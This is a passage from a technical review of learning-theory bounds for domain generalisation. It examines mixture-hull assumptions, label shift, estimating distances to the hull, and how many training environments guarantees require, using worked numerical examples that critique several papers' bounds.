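The intersection is more useful when ε is small and the training risks differ. Membership is also easy to interpret, since a new hospital belongs if it differs from each old one by no more than the old ones differ among themselves. If one rule in H labels every environment, a target in the intersection has risk at most R(h, Pi) + ε for every i, so the user can pick the training environment with the smallest risk. In the three-input example, Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is at distance 0.3 from P1 and 0.1 from P2, so it lies in the intersection although it is outside the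 hull. The bound is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which equals the true risk, whereas the hull distance alone guarantees only 0.5.

Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge that such gains may not matter for neural networks, whose large VC dimension dominates the bound. They suggest using PAC-Bayesian bounds instead, which apply to networks with randomised weights and can be much tighter. They note that their results also hold for these bounds. The intersection also depends on ε, so training methods that make the environments look alike may shrink it.

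### A bound that counts ε twice

*Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives separate bounds for targets inside and outside the hull. The bound for targets outside has the same form as the theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues. The bound for targets inside adds 2ε to the weighted training risk and the label term. This is looser than the corollary of Albuquerque and colleagues, which adds only ε, although Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe their bound as tighter.

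The second ε arises because Zhang, Luo and colleagues bound the distance from Pi to Q in two steps, from Pi to the nearest mixture and from there to Q, and allow ε for each. But a target inside the hull is its own nearest mixture, so the second distance is zero and the second ε is unnecessary. The lemma also bounds the distance from Pi to Q directly, since both are mixtures.

As a result, the bound drops when the target leaves the hull. In the three-input example, the bound adds 0.6 to the weighted training risk for a target just inside the hull, but only 0.31 for a target 0.01 outside it.

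The 2ε makes more sense under the paper's definition of out-of-distribution data, which differs from the condition in its theorem. The definition counts a target as out-of-distribution only if it is more than ε away from every mixture. Any other target has a hull distance of at most ε, so γ + ε is at most 2ε, and the bound holds for this wider set, although 2ε is still no tighter than γ + ε. Oddly, no target can count as out-of-distribution under this definition if two training environments share no inputs and H contains all predictors, because ε then takes its largest possible value of 1.

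The table shows the bounds for the equal mixture and for the target just outside the hull, assuming that H contains all eight predictors and that all environments share their labels.

| Bound | Equal mixture | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | What the user must know about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mixture, without ε | 0.25 | 0.40 | The nearest mixture and γ |
| Albuquerque and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.70 | The nearest mixture and γ |
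| Zhang, Luo and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.70 | The nearest mixture and γ |
| Largest training risk plus γ | 0.40 | 0.50 | γ |
| Smallest training risk plus ε | 0.40 | 0.40 | That it is within ε of each training environment |
| True risk | 0.25 | 0.40 | |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also use their theorem to explain why more training data may not reduce errors outside the hull. The bound is consistent with such failures but doesn't prove that they occur, because the actual error can be far below an upper bound. Only their experiments test whether the failures occur.

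### Later versions

Several later papers keep the spread term. *MADG* (Dayal, K B and colleagues, 2023) replaces the 0–1 loss with a margin loss, which is zero only if the correct class outscores every other class by a set margin. Its distance holds the predictor under study fixed and searches over one other predictor, whereas D searches over pairs. This makes the distance easier to optimise and leaves out disagreements that do not involve the predictor under study. The bound again adds γ, ε and an ideal joint loss to the weighted training losses. Since the margin loss is also an average over single draws, the identity for mixtures applies to it, and ε is again unnecessary when the weights are those of the nearest mixture.

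Applied papers have used the term in new fields. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) restates the theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues for identifying radio transmitters from their signals when the receiver changes. *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which is about labelling every pixel of an image, starts with a single training environment and creates others by altering the colours and lighting of its images. It then assumes that the target is an exact mixture of these environments, which makes γ zero, but retains the divergence between them. The result relies heavily on this assumption, even though mixtures of the altered images show only the scenes in the original collection.

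Other papers use the form without ε. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) starts with the weighted training risks plus a constant times the Wasserstein distance from the target to the mixture. It then replaces the risk in each training environment with the risk in the remaining ones, plus terms for changes in class frequencies and in features. Users can measure each training risk directly, so this second step motivates a training method but does not tighten the bound. *Beyond Normal References* (2026), on detecting anomalies from a few examples, likewise adds the distance from the target to a weighted mixture, plus a joint error term. It then simplifies the result by assuming that the target is an exact mixture and that some predictor does well on both.

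*Moment Alignment* (2025) also assumes an exact mixture. It bounds the target error using a transfer measure, which it bounds using only the training environments. But if the mixture includes the labels, the largest training risk is already a valid bound.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, avoid both λ and the divergences by weighting errors in each training environment by the density ratio Q(x)/Pi(x). If all environments share their labels and the target has no new inputs, the weighted average equals R(h, Q) exactly. The bound then only restates the target risk, and calculating it requires knowing Q. They present it as tighter than the bound of Albuquerque and colleagues, but in part of the comparison they treat the density ratio as a constant and drop it. With shared labels, that leaves only the training risk, which is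 not an upper bound on the target risk. For h trained on P1 and used on P2, the training risk is 0.1 and the target risk is 0.4.

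## What must be assumed about the labels?

A predictor that made no mistakes in training can still be wrong on a target whose inputs lie in the hull, because the same inputs may have different labels in the target. In the three-input example, let g be the predictor that outputs 0 on a and 1 on b, which is right on all the training data. Suppose the target has the same input distribution as the equal mixture, with probability 0.75 on a and 0.25 on b, but b has label 0 instead of 1. Then g is wrong whenever b occurs, so its error rate is 0.25.

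This target and the equal mixture have the same input distribution, so every distance between their input distributions is zero. The training risks of g are also zero, so a bound built only from these quantities would be zero. Unlabelled target data would not reveal the problem, because the inputs are distributed as expected. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a learned representation causes the same kind of failure.

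### Four ways to restrict the labels

Covariate shift is the assumption that all environments share one labelling rule. It rules out the flipped-label example, because a target with the same inputs is then an exact mixture of joint distributions, and g makes no errors on it. Albuquerque and colleagues note that most work on adaptation and generalisation assumes covariate shift.

The alternatives allow the labels to change and add a cost to the bound. In this example, all three costs are the same:

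- The label-mismatch term is the probability that the labelling rules of the target and the mixture differ. They differ only on b, so it is 0.25.
- The ideal joint error λ is also 0.25, because any single predictor is wrong about b in either the mixture or the target.
- The total variation between joint distributions is at least 0.25 for every mixture, because the pair of b with label 0 never occurs in training. The equal mixture is exactly that close.

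Each of these gives g a bound of 0.25, which is its true error rate.

Label noise can increase λ without increasing the mismatch term. Suppose all environments follow the same rule, but 10% of labels are wrong at random. If the target is an exact mixture, the joint distance is zero, and so is the mismatch term, which for random labels is the average difference in the probability of label 1. But λ is at least 0.2, because every predictor errs at least 10% of the time in both the mixture and the target. For a predictor with a risk of 0.1 everywhere, the bound that uses λ is therefore 0.3.

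The mismatch term can be used even if the labelling rule is not in H, as long as total variation replaces the H-divergence. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) states such a bound for a trained predictor. It also bounds how much worse that predictor is than the best one in H for the target, and this second bound doubles both the mismatch and the distance. In the flipped-label example, always answering 0 would be perfect in the target, so g is 0.25 worse than the best predictor, while the doubled bound allows 0.5.

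Nobody can verify any of these four restrictions without target labels. Training labels can refute covariate shift if two training environments label the same input differently. But even if the training environments agree, the target may label inputs differently, as the flipped-label example shows. Unlabelled target inputs can show that the target is outside the hull of joint distributions if their distribution lies outside the hull of input distributions, but they cannot show that the target is inside. Anyone with enough target labels to estimate the mismatch could measure the predictor's error directly, so the mismatch terms are mainly useful for stating assumptions.

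### A divergence that ignores the labels

The bound in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* uses the hull of joint distributions and has separate terms for changes in the inputs and changes in the label probabilities at a given input. However, the paper defines the second term in a way that makes it always zero.

In the paper, labels and predictions are −1 or 1, so the product y × h(x) is 1 when h is right and −1 when it is wrong. The divergence between two joint distributions compares how often two such products, y × h(x) and y × h′(x), differ under each. Both products contain the same y, so they differ exactly when h(x) and h′(x) differ. The divergence between the joint distributions therefore equals the divergence between their input distributions. In the flipped-label example this divergence is zero, and the bound covers the error only because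 the bound includes λ.

A simple repair is to compare how often the product of the label and the prediction equals −1 in each environment. That frequency is the predictor's error rate, so the largest difference between environments is the largest change in risk for any predictor in H.

### How a mixture assigns labels

When training environments label the same input differently, the labelling rule of their mixture depends on how often each one produces that input. The mixture M gives the pair (x, y) a probability equal to the sum of πiPi(x)Pi(y|x), where Pi(y|x) is the probability of label y at input x in environment i. Dividing by the probability of x in the mixture gives

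M(y|x) = [π1P1(x)P1(y|x) + … + πkPk(x)Pk(y|x)] / [π1P1(x) + … + πkPk(x)].

These are the same weights that Mansour and colleagues use to combine separately trained predictors.

Albuquerque and colleagues instead average the labelling rules with the constant weights π1 to πk. The two averages agree at x if the environments all label x the same way or all produce x equally often, but can otherwise differ.

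Suppose P2 now gives b label 0, while P1 still gives it label 1. In the equal mixture, b comes from P1 with probability 0.05 and from P2 with probability 0.2, so b has label 1 with probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Constant weights would make that probability 0.5. If the target is the equal mixture, the true mismatch is zero, but constant weights give a mismatch of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

Constant weights can also make the mismatch too small. Suppose a target has the same inputs, but b has label 1 half the time. Constant weights then give a mismatch of zero. The predictor that always outputs 0 has risk 0.1 in P1 and 0 in P2, an average of 0.05, but its risk in this target is 0.125. Adding only the mismatch to the average gives 0.05, which is below the target risk and so is not a valid bound. With density weights, the mismatch is 0.075 and the bound is 0.125, which equals the target risk.

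The theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues still holds in this case if H contains all eight predictors, because it also adds the spread of 0.3. More generally, if the target's inputs match the mixture, the spread in total variation is at least as large as the error from using constant weights. Dropping the spread to tighten the bound therefore requires density weights, unless the environments share their labels.

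### When the share of each class changes

Density weights matter a lot when environments differ in how common each class is. We adapt an example from *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning* to two clinics. A blood measurement is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean −1 in healthy patients and mean 1 in sick ones. At the first clinic 90% of patients are sick, and at the second 10% are.

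A patient with a measurement of 1 is sick with probability 98.5% at the first clinic and 45.1% at the second, so covariate shift fails even though the disease affects the measurement in the same way at both. But any clinic where between 10% and 90% of patients are sick is an exact mixture of the two, so the identity for mixtures still applies. The best predictor for the first clinic has an error rate of about 7% there and 49% at the second, so its error rate is 28% at a clinic with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. At that clinic, a patient with a measurement of 1 is sick with probability 88.1%, whereas averaging the first two clinics' probabilities with constant weights of one half would give 71.8%.

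This makes the hull of joint distributions a natural assumption when only the class proportions change. Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the label of a given input doesn't depend on the environment, as with photographs of dogs.

### Combining predictors when labels conflict

Conflicting labels also limit what a combination of separately trained predictors can achieve. In the version of the example where P1 and P2 give b different labels, each environment can have a perfect predictor. But in the equal mixture of P1 and P2, b has label 1 with probability 1/5, so any predictor that outputs 0 or 1 has an error rate of at least 0.05.

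Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless prove that, for predictors that output probabilities, some combination has a loss of at most r + δ on every mixture of joint distributions, even if the labels conflict. Their combination weights each predictor by the joint density of the input and the label. Only P1 produces b with label 1, so its predictor gets almost all the weight for that label, and the combination gives label 1 a probability of about 1. Label 0 likewise gets a probability of about 1. The cross-entropy is close to zero for both labels, but the two "probabilities" sum to about 2.

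When Hoffman and colleagues rescale the probabilities to sum to one, they prove the same guarantee only for environments that have the same label probabilities. For conflicting labels, they also give a combination that weights predictors by input density alone. Its guarantee weakens as the Rényi divergence between the label distributions grows. In the example this divergence is infinite, because each environment gives b a label that the other never gives it.

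### Why covariate shift may not be enough

A shared labelling rule says nothing about inputs that the training data lack, even if those inputs are close to familiar ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine how much this matters for a learner that has labelled data from one training environment and unlabelled inputs from the target. They consider three assumptions:

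1. The inputs are close in D, the distance based on disagreements between predictors in H.
2. The ideal joint error λ is small.
3. Covariate shift holds.

The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues shows that the first two assumptions are sufficient together. Covariate shift cannot replace either one and is unnecessary when both hold.

An example with 2,000 points, numbered in order along a line, shows why close inputs and covariate shift are not sufficient. The training environment produces the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target produces the even-numbered ones. H contains threshold rules, which output 1 up to some point and 0 after it. Two such rules disagree on an interval, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so D is only 0.001.

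The environments have no inputs in common, so covariate shift holds whether the target's labels are all 0 or all 1. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases sum to 1. Therefore, for any learner and any sample size, the error rate is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues extend this result to every class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

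A small overlap between the environments hardly helps. Suppose the training environment produced even-numbered points one time in a million. If the environments shared a labeling rule, the labels of those points would follow the same rule as in the target environment, but a sample of 10,000 training examples would almost certainly contain none of them.

The argument fails if the distance is total variation, because the total variation between the odd and even points is 1. A bound for targets near the hull therefore needs λ if it measures γ by disagreements in H, but assuming covariate shift is enough if it measures γ in total variation.

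The other insufficient pair is covariate shift and a small λ. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.95, interleaved with the training inputs so that none coincide. If the target's labels are all 1, the predictor that always outputs 1 is perfect in the target and wrong on 10% of the training data. If they are all 0, the predictor that outputs 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it is perfect in the target and wrong on 5% of the training data. So λ is at most 0.1 in both cases, but the learner again cannot tell which case it is in. The bound does not rule out failure because D is 0.95.

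The same construction shows that reweighting training examples to resemble the target's inputs can be dangerous. Without reweighting, ERM picks the threshold at 0.85. With reweighting, the training examples above 0.95 dominate, and the learner always outputs 1. This lowers the error rate from 1 to 0 if the target's labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0.

These examples are artificial, but real inputs such as photographs also seldom repeat, so two samples are usually consistent with covariate shift whatever their labels are. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the environments are related. In some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, but in domain generalisation the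 learner has no target inputs.

### Mixing average labels

When labels are numbers, one can restrict the average label at each input instead of the whole label distribution. Freni and colleagues assume that the target's regression function, which gives these averages, is in the hull of the training regression functions. The target's average label at each input is then a weighted average of the training environments' average labels. Using the same weights at every input is correct here because the assumption concerns the averages directly.

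A target whose regression function is in the convex hull of the training regression functions need not be a mixture of the training distributions. Suppose the average label is 0 in one training environment and 2 in another, with little noise. An equal mixture of the two has labels near 0 and near 2, but the target can have all its labels near 1, which neither training environment produces.

Freni and colleagues prove that the worst case over this hull is still a training environment if the inputs have the same distribution and the label noise has the same variance in every environment. A predictor's mean squared error is then the noise variance plus the average squared gap between its prediction and the target's regression function. The gap changes linearly with the weights, so its square is convex and is largest when all the weight is on one environment. If the noise variance is 1, for example,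 always predicting 1 has an error of 2 in both training environments and 1 in the target halfway between them.

The condition on inputs is necessary because a target could otherwise produce mostly inputs on which the predictor does badly. A user can relax it by obtaining unlabelled target inputs and letting only the label distributions vary within their hull. In the worst case, the target's inputs are then labelled as they would be in one of the training environments. The user can't calculate the risk in this case from the training risks, but can estimate it by reweighting the training data if they cover the target's inputs.

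Changes in the input distribution also affect which predictor is best. Freni and colleagues give an example with three environments in which the average label is 3x, −3x and 2x, and the noise variance is 1. In the first and third environments, 90% of inputs are between 0 and 4 and the rest are between −4 and 0. In the second, these shares are reversed. Among constant-weight averages of the three regression functions, the one with the smallest worst-environment error always predicts 0, and that error is 49. Predicting 2.4x for positive inputs and −2.4x for negative ones lowers it to 18.28. This predictor gives the second environment most of the weight only on negative inputs, where most of that environment's data lie. A constant-weight average cannot do this because it uses the same weights for every input.

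### How unequal noise moves the worst case

If the noise variance differs between environments, the worst squared error over the hull of regression functions may not occur at a training environment. Suppose there is only one input and two training environments. The quiet one has an average label of 0 and a noise variance of 1, and the noisy one has an average label of 2 and a noise variance of 9. No predictor can have an error below 9 in the noisy environment, so worst-environment training predicts 2, which has an error of 9 there and 5 in the quiet environment.

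Suppose the target has the quiet environment's average label and the noisy environment's variance. Its regression function is in the hull, but predicting 2 gives an error of 4 + 9 = 13, more than in either training environment. Freni and colleagues prove the failure with a target noisier than all the training environments, but here it occurs with a target no noisier than the noisy training environment. The target is not a mixture of the two joint distributions. For any such mixture, the error would be at most 9.

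The result still holds under unequal noise for two other measures of performance, regret and negative reward. Regret is the predictor's squared error minus the lowest squared error that any predictor in H achieves in the same environment. Negative reward is the predictor's squared error minus the squared error of always predicting 0. The noise variance cancels in both cases, but the result for regret also requires H to contain every weighted average of the training regression functions. The table shows the prediction that minimises the largest value of each measure over the two training environments.

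| Measure | Best prediction | Quiet environment | Noisy environment | Target with quiet average and noisy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Regret | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under squared error, the noisy environment determines the prediction, while regret gives the two average labels equal weight. Negative reward leads to a more cautious prediction, because any prediction above 0 would do worse than 0 in the quiet environment. Negative reward also depends on where zero is on the label scale.

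Freni and colleagues prove that the worst regret over the hull of joint distributions is also at a training environment, even if the inputs change. Regret is not linear in the mixture, because the best predictor changes with the weights. But a single predictor cannot do better on a mixture than separate predictors chosen for each environment do on average. The lowest achievable error on a mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable errors in the training environments. Since regret is risk minus the lowest achievable error, the regret on a mixture is at most the weighted average of the training regrets.

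Estimating regret requires estimating the lowest achievable error in each environment, which Freni and colleagues do by fitting a separate model to each one. A bound on regret also does not limit the error itself. In the target from the table, always predicting 1 has a regret of 1 but a squared error of 10. If the noise variance were 100, the regret would still be 1, but the error would be 101.

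## How can one tell whether a new environment is in or near the hull?

### Exact mixtures are rare

The hull of k training environments has at most k − 1 dimensions, because k weights that sum to one determine a mixture. The set of possible target distributions usually has far more dimensions. Suppose hospitals record ten yes-or-no facts about each patient. There are 1,024 possible records, so a distribution over them has 1,023 probabilities that can vary freely. The hull of twenty hospitals has at most 19 dimensions, so a new hospital's distribution would have to satisfy at least 1,004 independent equations to be an exact mixture. In the three-input example, the hull is a line segment inside the triangle of possible input distributions, so a target picked at random from the triangle will almost surely lie outside the hull.

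Training on more diverse data, as Albuquerque and colleagues recommend, does little to change this. Each new environment adds at most one dimension to the hull, so twenty more hospitals would remove at most 20 of the 1,004 equations. The added hospitals might bring the hull closer to likely targets but would rarely make it contain them.

A target can fall inside the hull much more easily when environments differ only in the proportions of a few fixed groups. With three groups, every environment is a mixture of the same three distributions, so all possible targets lie in two dimensions. The hull of twenty training environments is then usually a polygon with an interior, so a target can fall inside it without any coincidence.

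*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) describes a realistic case from blood testing, in which each patient is an environment. A machine measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist then has to pick out one type of cell, such as the lymphocytes that matter in diagnosing leukaemia. Suppose there are two types of cell, each with the same distribution of measurements in everyone, and lymphocytes make up from 20% to 60% of the cells in the training patients. The distribution for a new patient with 45% lymphocytes is then an exact mixture of the training distributions. A patient with 90% lymphocytes is outside the hull, at a total variation distance of at most 0.3.

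Even here, a new patient can easily fall outside the hull. If 20 patients arrive in random order and no two have the same share of lymphocytes, the last has the highest or lowest share with probability 2/20, or 10%. Blanchard and colleagues also note biological and technical variation between patients. If that variation shifts the measurements of a given cell type, an exact mixture is again unlikely.

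### Between two environments but outside their hull

A shift in the measurements can take a target out of the hull even if its values lie midway between those seen in training. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 1 in the target. Only the equal mixture of the training environments has the target's mean, but its variance is 2 because the training means differ, so no mixture matches the target.

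By symmetry, swapping the two weights does not change a mixture's distance from the target. The distance is also convex in the weights, so the equal mixture is the nearest.

| Compared with N(1,1) | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) or N(2,1) alone | 0.38 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The midpoint's distance from the hull depends on how much the training environments overlap. The target halfway between them is about 0.002 from the nearest mixture in total variation if their means are 0 and 0.2, but about 0.98 away if their means are 0 and 10. Data from two scanners with very different settings therefore provide little information about a scanner set halfway between them, unless the predictor or the labels are known to change smoothly.

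This difference is easy to overlook when generating artificial training environments. *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization* (Cao and Chen, 2024) defines a mixture correctly but then replaces it with a single normal distribution. The mean of this distribution is the weighted average of the environments' means, and its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. With equal weights on N(0,1) and N(2,1), the result is N(1, 1/2), the distribution of the average of one draw from each environment. Its total variation distance from the nearest mixture is about 0.37, which is larger than the distance for N(1,1). Such environments may still add useful variety to the training data, but the identity for mixtures does not apply to them.

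### Estimating the hull distance

Once unlabelled inputs from the target arrive, a user can estimate γ in three steps:

1. Fit the mixture weights so that the weighted training inputs resemble the target inputs. With MMD, the squared distance is a quadratic function of the weights, which standard software can minimise.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish target inputs from inputs drawn from the fitted mixture.
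3. Measure the classifier's error rate e on fresh inputs, half from each source. As before, this gives an estimated distance of 1 − 2e.

In the normal example, the best classifier labels an input "target" when its measurement is between about −0.1 and 2.1. That interval contains 73% of the target's inputs and 52% of the mixture's. The classifier's error rate is 39.7%, which gives the distance of 0.21.

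The fit has to use more than averages. Matching only the mean would make the equal mixture look like a perfect fit, although its variance is twice the target's. Poorly fitted weights make the bound looser but do not invalidate it, because it holds for every mixture.

If the weights and classifier are chosen beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,476 fresh inputs from each source are enough to measure the difference in how often the classifier answers "target" to within 0.05, with probability 95%. But the bound depends on the largest difference that any classifier in the class can achieve, so the estimate is too low if training missed the best classifier.

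Measuring the difference on the training data tends to overestimate the distance, because a rich class can memorise which inputs came from which source. The measured distance could then be 1 even between two samples from the same hospital. A proper upper limit has to include both the measured distance and the sampling term from the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, which can be large for a rich class.

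### What a weak classifier misses

The bound can be false if the classifier is too simple. Suppose H contains threshold rules, which output 1 above some value and 0 below it, and the user also trains a threshold rule to distinguish the target from the mixture. In the normal example, the best such rule has an error rate of about 44.8%, so the estimated distance is only 0.10.

Suppose the true labelling rule has its threshold at −0.1 and the predictor has its threshold at 2.1. The predictor is wrong on everything in between, so its risk is 0.52 in both training environments and 0.73 in the target. Adding 0.10 to the training risk gives 0.62, which is below the target risk. The correct distance is 0.21, because two threshold rules disagree on an interval. The classifier in step 2 must therefore be able to pick out any set on which two predictors in H disagree.

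A very powerful classifier causes the opposite problem. On medical scans, it might identify the target environment by a manufacturer's mark in the corner, giving a distance near 1. The resulting bound would be valid but too loose to be useful, even if every predictor in H ignores the mark.

A small estimate also concerns only the inputs. As the flipped-label example showed, a target's inputs can match a mixture's perfectly while its labels differ.

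### Before any target data arrive

Without target data, γ is an assumption, but the training environments can provide some evidence about it. Suppose a user has 19 training hospitals, leaves out each in turn, measures its distance from the hull of the other 18, and finds that the largest distance is 0.12. If these hospitals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, the chance that the new hospital is more than 0.12 from the hull of the 19 is at most 5%.

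This is because exchangeability makes each of the 20 hospitals equally likely to be the farthest from the hull of the other 19, so the new one is strictly farthest with probability at most 1/20. The user measured distances from hulls of only 18 hospitals. Leaving out a hospital cannot bring the hull closer, so the 0.12 is, if anything, too high. This argument does not account for errors in estimating the distances.

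### Bounding the risk directly

A user who accepts exchangeability can apply the same argument directly to risks, without considering the hull. If the target and k environments not used to train a fixed predictor are exchangeable, the chance that the predictor's risk is higher on the target than on any of the k environments is at most 1/(k + 1). This bound is 1% with 99 held-out environments, 5% with 19, and 20% with four, as in many benchmark collections.

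This gives the same kind of limit as the hull does, the largest risk over a set of known environments. The limit always holds for exact mixtures but can fail for random draws. However, the random-draw limit allows the target to be far from every mixture and to label its inputs differently.

The argument concerns true risks, and estimating them loosens the bound slightly. With 600 labelled examples from each held-out environment, the largest measured error rate plus 0.05 exceeds the target's risk with probability at least 90%. Half of the remaining 10% covers the chance that the target has a higher risk than every held-out environment. The other half covers the chance of underestimating the risk in the worst held-out environment by more than 0.05. Underestimating the risk in the other held-out environments doesn't invalidate the bound.

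Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* to build prediction intervals for numerical labels. They train a predictor on some environments and, in each held-out environment, find the error size that about 90% of predictions stay within. With 19 held-out environments, they take the largest of these error sizes and extend every interval by that amount on both sides of the prediction. With probability at least 95%, the intervals contain at least 90% of the labels in a new environment. With 39 held-out environments, the second-largest error size is enough, and with 99, the fifth-largest is. With fewer than 19, the method cannot achieve that 95% probability with finite intervals.

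When there are few environments, holding some out leaves even fewer for training. Duchi and colleagues therefore also give a method that leaves out each environment in turn, trains a predictor on the rest, and widens the interval to include all of the predictors' predictions. In their experiments, this tended to give smaller prediction sets when training environments were few, while the single split did better when there were many.

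The 5% is an average over draws of all 20 environments, so it does not describe the failure rate for the particular 19 that a user has. The difference matters for a company that will install one predictor in hundreds of clinics. If the environments are independent draws and their risks vary continuously, there is a 38% chance that more than 5% of future environments will have risks above the largest of the 19. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 held-out environments, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

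The failures may also be concentrated in one type of environment. If 5% of clinics are rural, a predictor could satisfy the guarantee and still fail at every rural clinic. Duchi and colleagues prove that a guarantee for each environment separately is impossible without further assumptions, although approximate versions can hold.

### Choosing a predictor by its quantile

If environments are drawn at random, one can also train for an objective between average and worst-case risk. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, choose the predictor with the lowest α-quantile of risk. This quantile is the smallest value r such that the risk in a random environment is at most r with probability at least α. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments of probability zero, and α = 0.5 gives the median.

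The choice of α can change which predictor is best. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) compares a predictor with an error rate of 0.3 in every environment and one with no errors in half of the environments and an error rate of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error rate is lower, at 0.25. Minimising the median error rate also selects the second. At α = 0.9, quantile risk minimisation selects the first because its quantile is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the second.

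The distribution of risks is unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate it by smoothing the risks observed in training. The smoothed distribution extends beyond the largest observed risk, and the smoothing rule determines how far. When α is close to 1, the estimated quantile therefore depends heavily on an assumption about environments with higher risk than any in the training data.

Their theorem bounds the error of this estimate for all predictors in H at once. Apart from sampling error within environments, the true quantile at level α − b − s is at most the estimated quantile at level α. Here b is the bias from smoothing and s is a slack that the user chooses. For the usual smoothing methods, the chance of failure due to the draw of k environments is at most

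8C × exp(−ks²/64),

where C is the number of risk distributions needed to approximate, to within s/16, every one that the method could estimate.

Even if C = 1 and b = 0, a slack of 0.05 with a 5% chance of failure requires about 130,000 environments. With fewer than 325, the slack must exceed 1, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound needs many environments, but argue that the method works well with fewer.

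One test uses photographs of animals from 243 cameras for training and from 48 new cameras for testing. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on the new cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

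Training for the 99% quantile lowers the worst loss by about a third compared with ERM, while Group DRO does worse than ERM in every column. The theorem cannot explain these gains because it is uninformative for 243 environments. The test cameras also may not be random draws from the same source as the training cameras, since Eastwood and colleagues note that this benchmark tends to use harder environments for testing.

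### How many environments a learner needs

Dwork, Hu and Shao define the domain shattering dimension, a count that depends on how the error rates of the predictors in H vary across the possible environments. Suppose we want an error rate of at most 0.3 in nearly all environments, and some predictor in H achieves less than 0.2 in every one. A set of environments is "shattered" if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some predictor has an error rate below 0.2 throughout the first part and above 0.3 throughout the second. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

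If this dimension is v, a model produced by worst-environment training on k random environments has an error rate above 0.3 in at most a fraction of order v/k of all environments, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes enough examples to estimate the error rates accurately. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that no method can do much better in general, though their proof slightly enlarges the set of environments and uses a somewhat stricter error threshold.

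The dimension v can be very small even for a rich H. Suppose there are 100 clinics and H contains one predictor that is right everywhere, plus 100 others that each fail at a different clinic. No predictor fails at two clinics, so no pair is shattered and v = 1. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that v is also 1 when all environments are close to each other under a version of the H-divergence. But in the worst case, v is of order d × log(1/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the gap between the two error levels. For d = 1000 and m = 0.1 this is about 2,300, so finding a predictor that fails in at most 5% of environments would take on the order of 46,000 training environments.

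The number of labels needed need not grow with the number of environments. Dwork and colleagues' result for rural clinics removes the factor of k by tolerating failures in a small fraction of the training environments. They extend this result to randomly drawn environments, where the learner can collect labels from only a random subset of the draw. The tolerated fraction adds to the failure rate on new environments, and the number of environments drawn must still grow with v.

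Cao and Chen bound the average risk instead, with a PAC-Bayesian theorem. Their learner chooses a probability distribution over predictors, and the bound adds a penalty for how far the learner's choices move from ones fixed before training. With 95% confidence, the average risk in a new environment is at most the average training risk plus a term for the number of examples and a term for the number of environments,

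√[(A + ln(20k)) / (2(k − 1))],

where A is the penalty. More examples per environment do not reduce this second term. Even with A = 0, it is 0.07 for 1,000 environments, 0.20 for 100 and 1.01 for three. Three is the usual number for PACS, a benchmark of photos, art, cartoons and sketches that Cao and Chen discuss, where researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth.

In the theorem, A compares two distributions that describe the learner's choices before and after training, so a small value of A does not show that the target is near the training environments. Cao and Chen nevertheless interpret A as a distance between the training and target environments and conclude that it shrinks as environments accumulate.

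### Whether environments are random draws

All of these bounds assume that a random process produces environments. Wang and colleagues object to this assumption on the grounds that the space of environments is infinite-dimensional and nonlinear. They write that Blanchard and colleagues only work around the problem.

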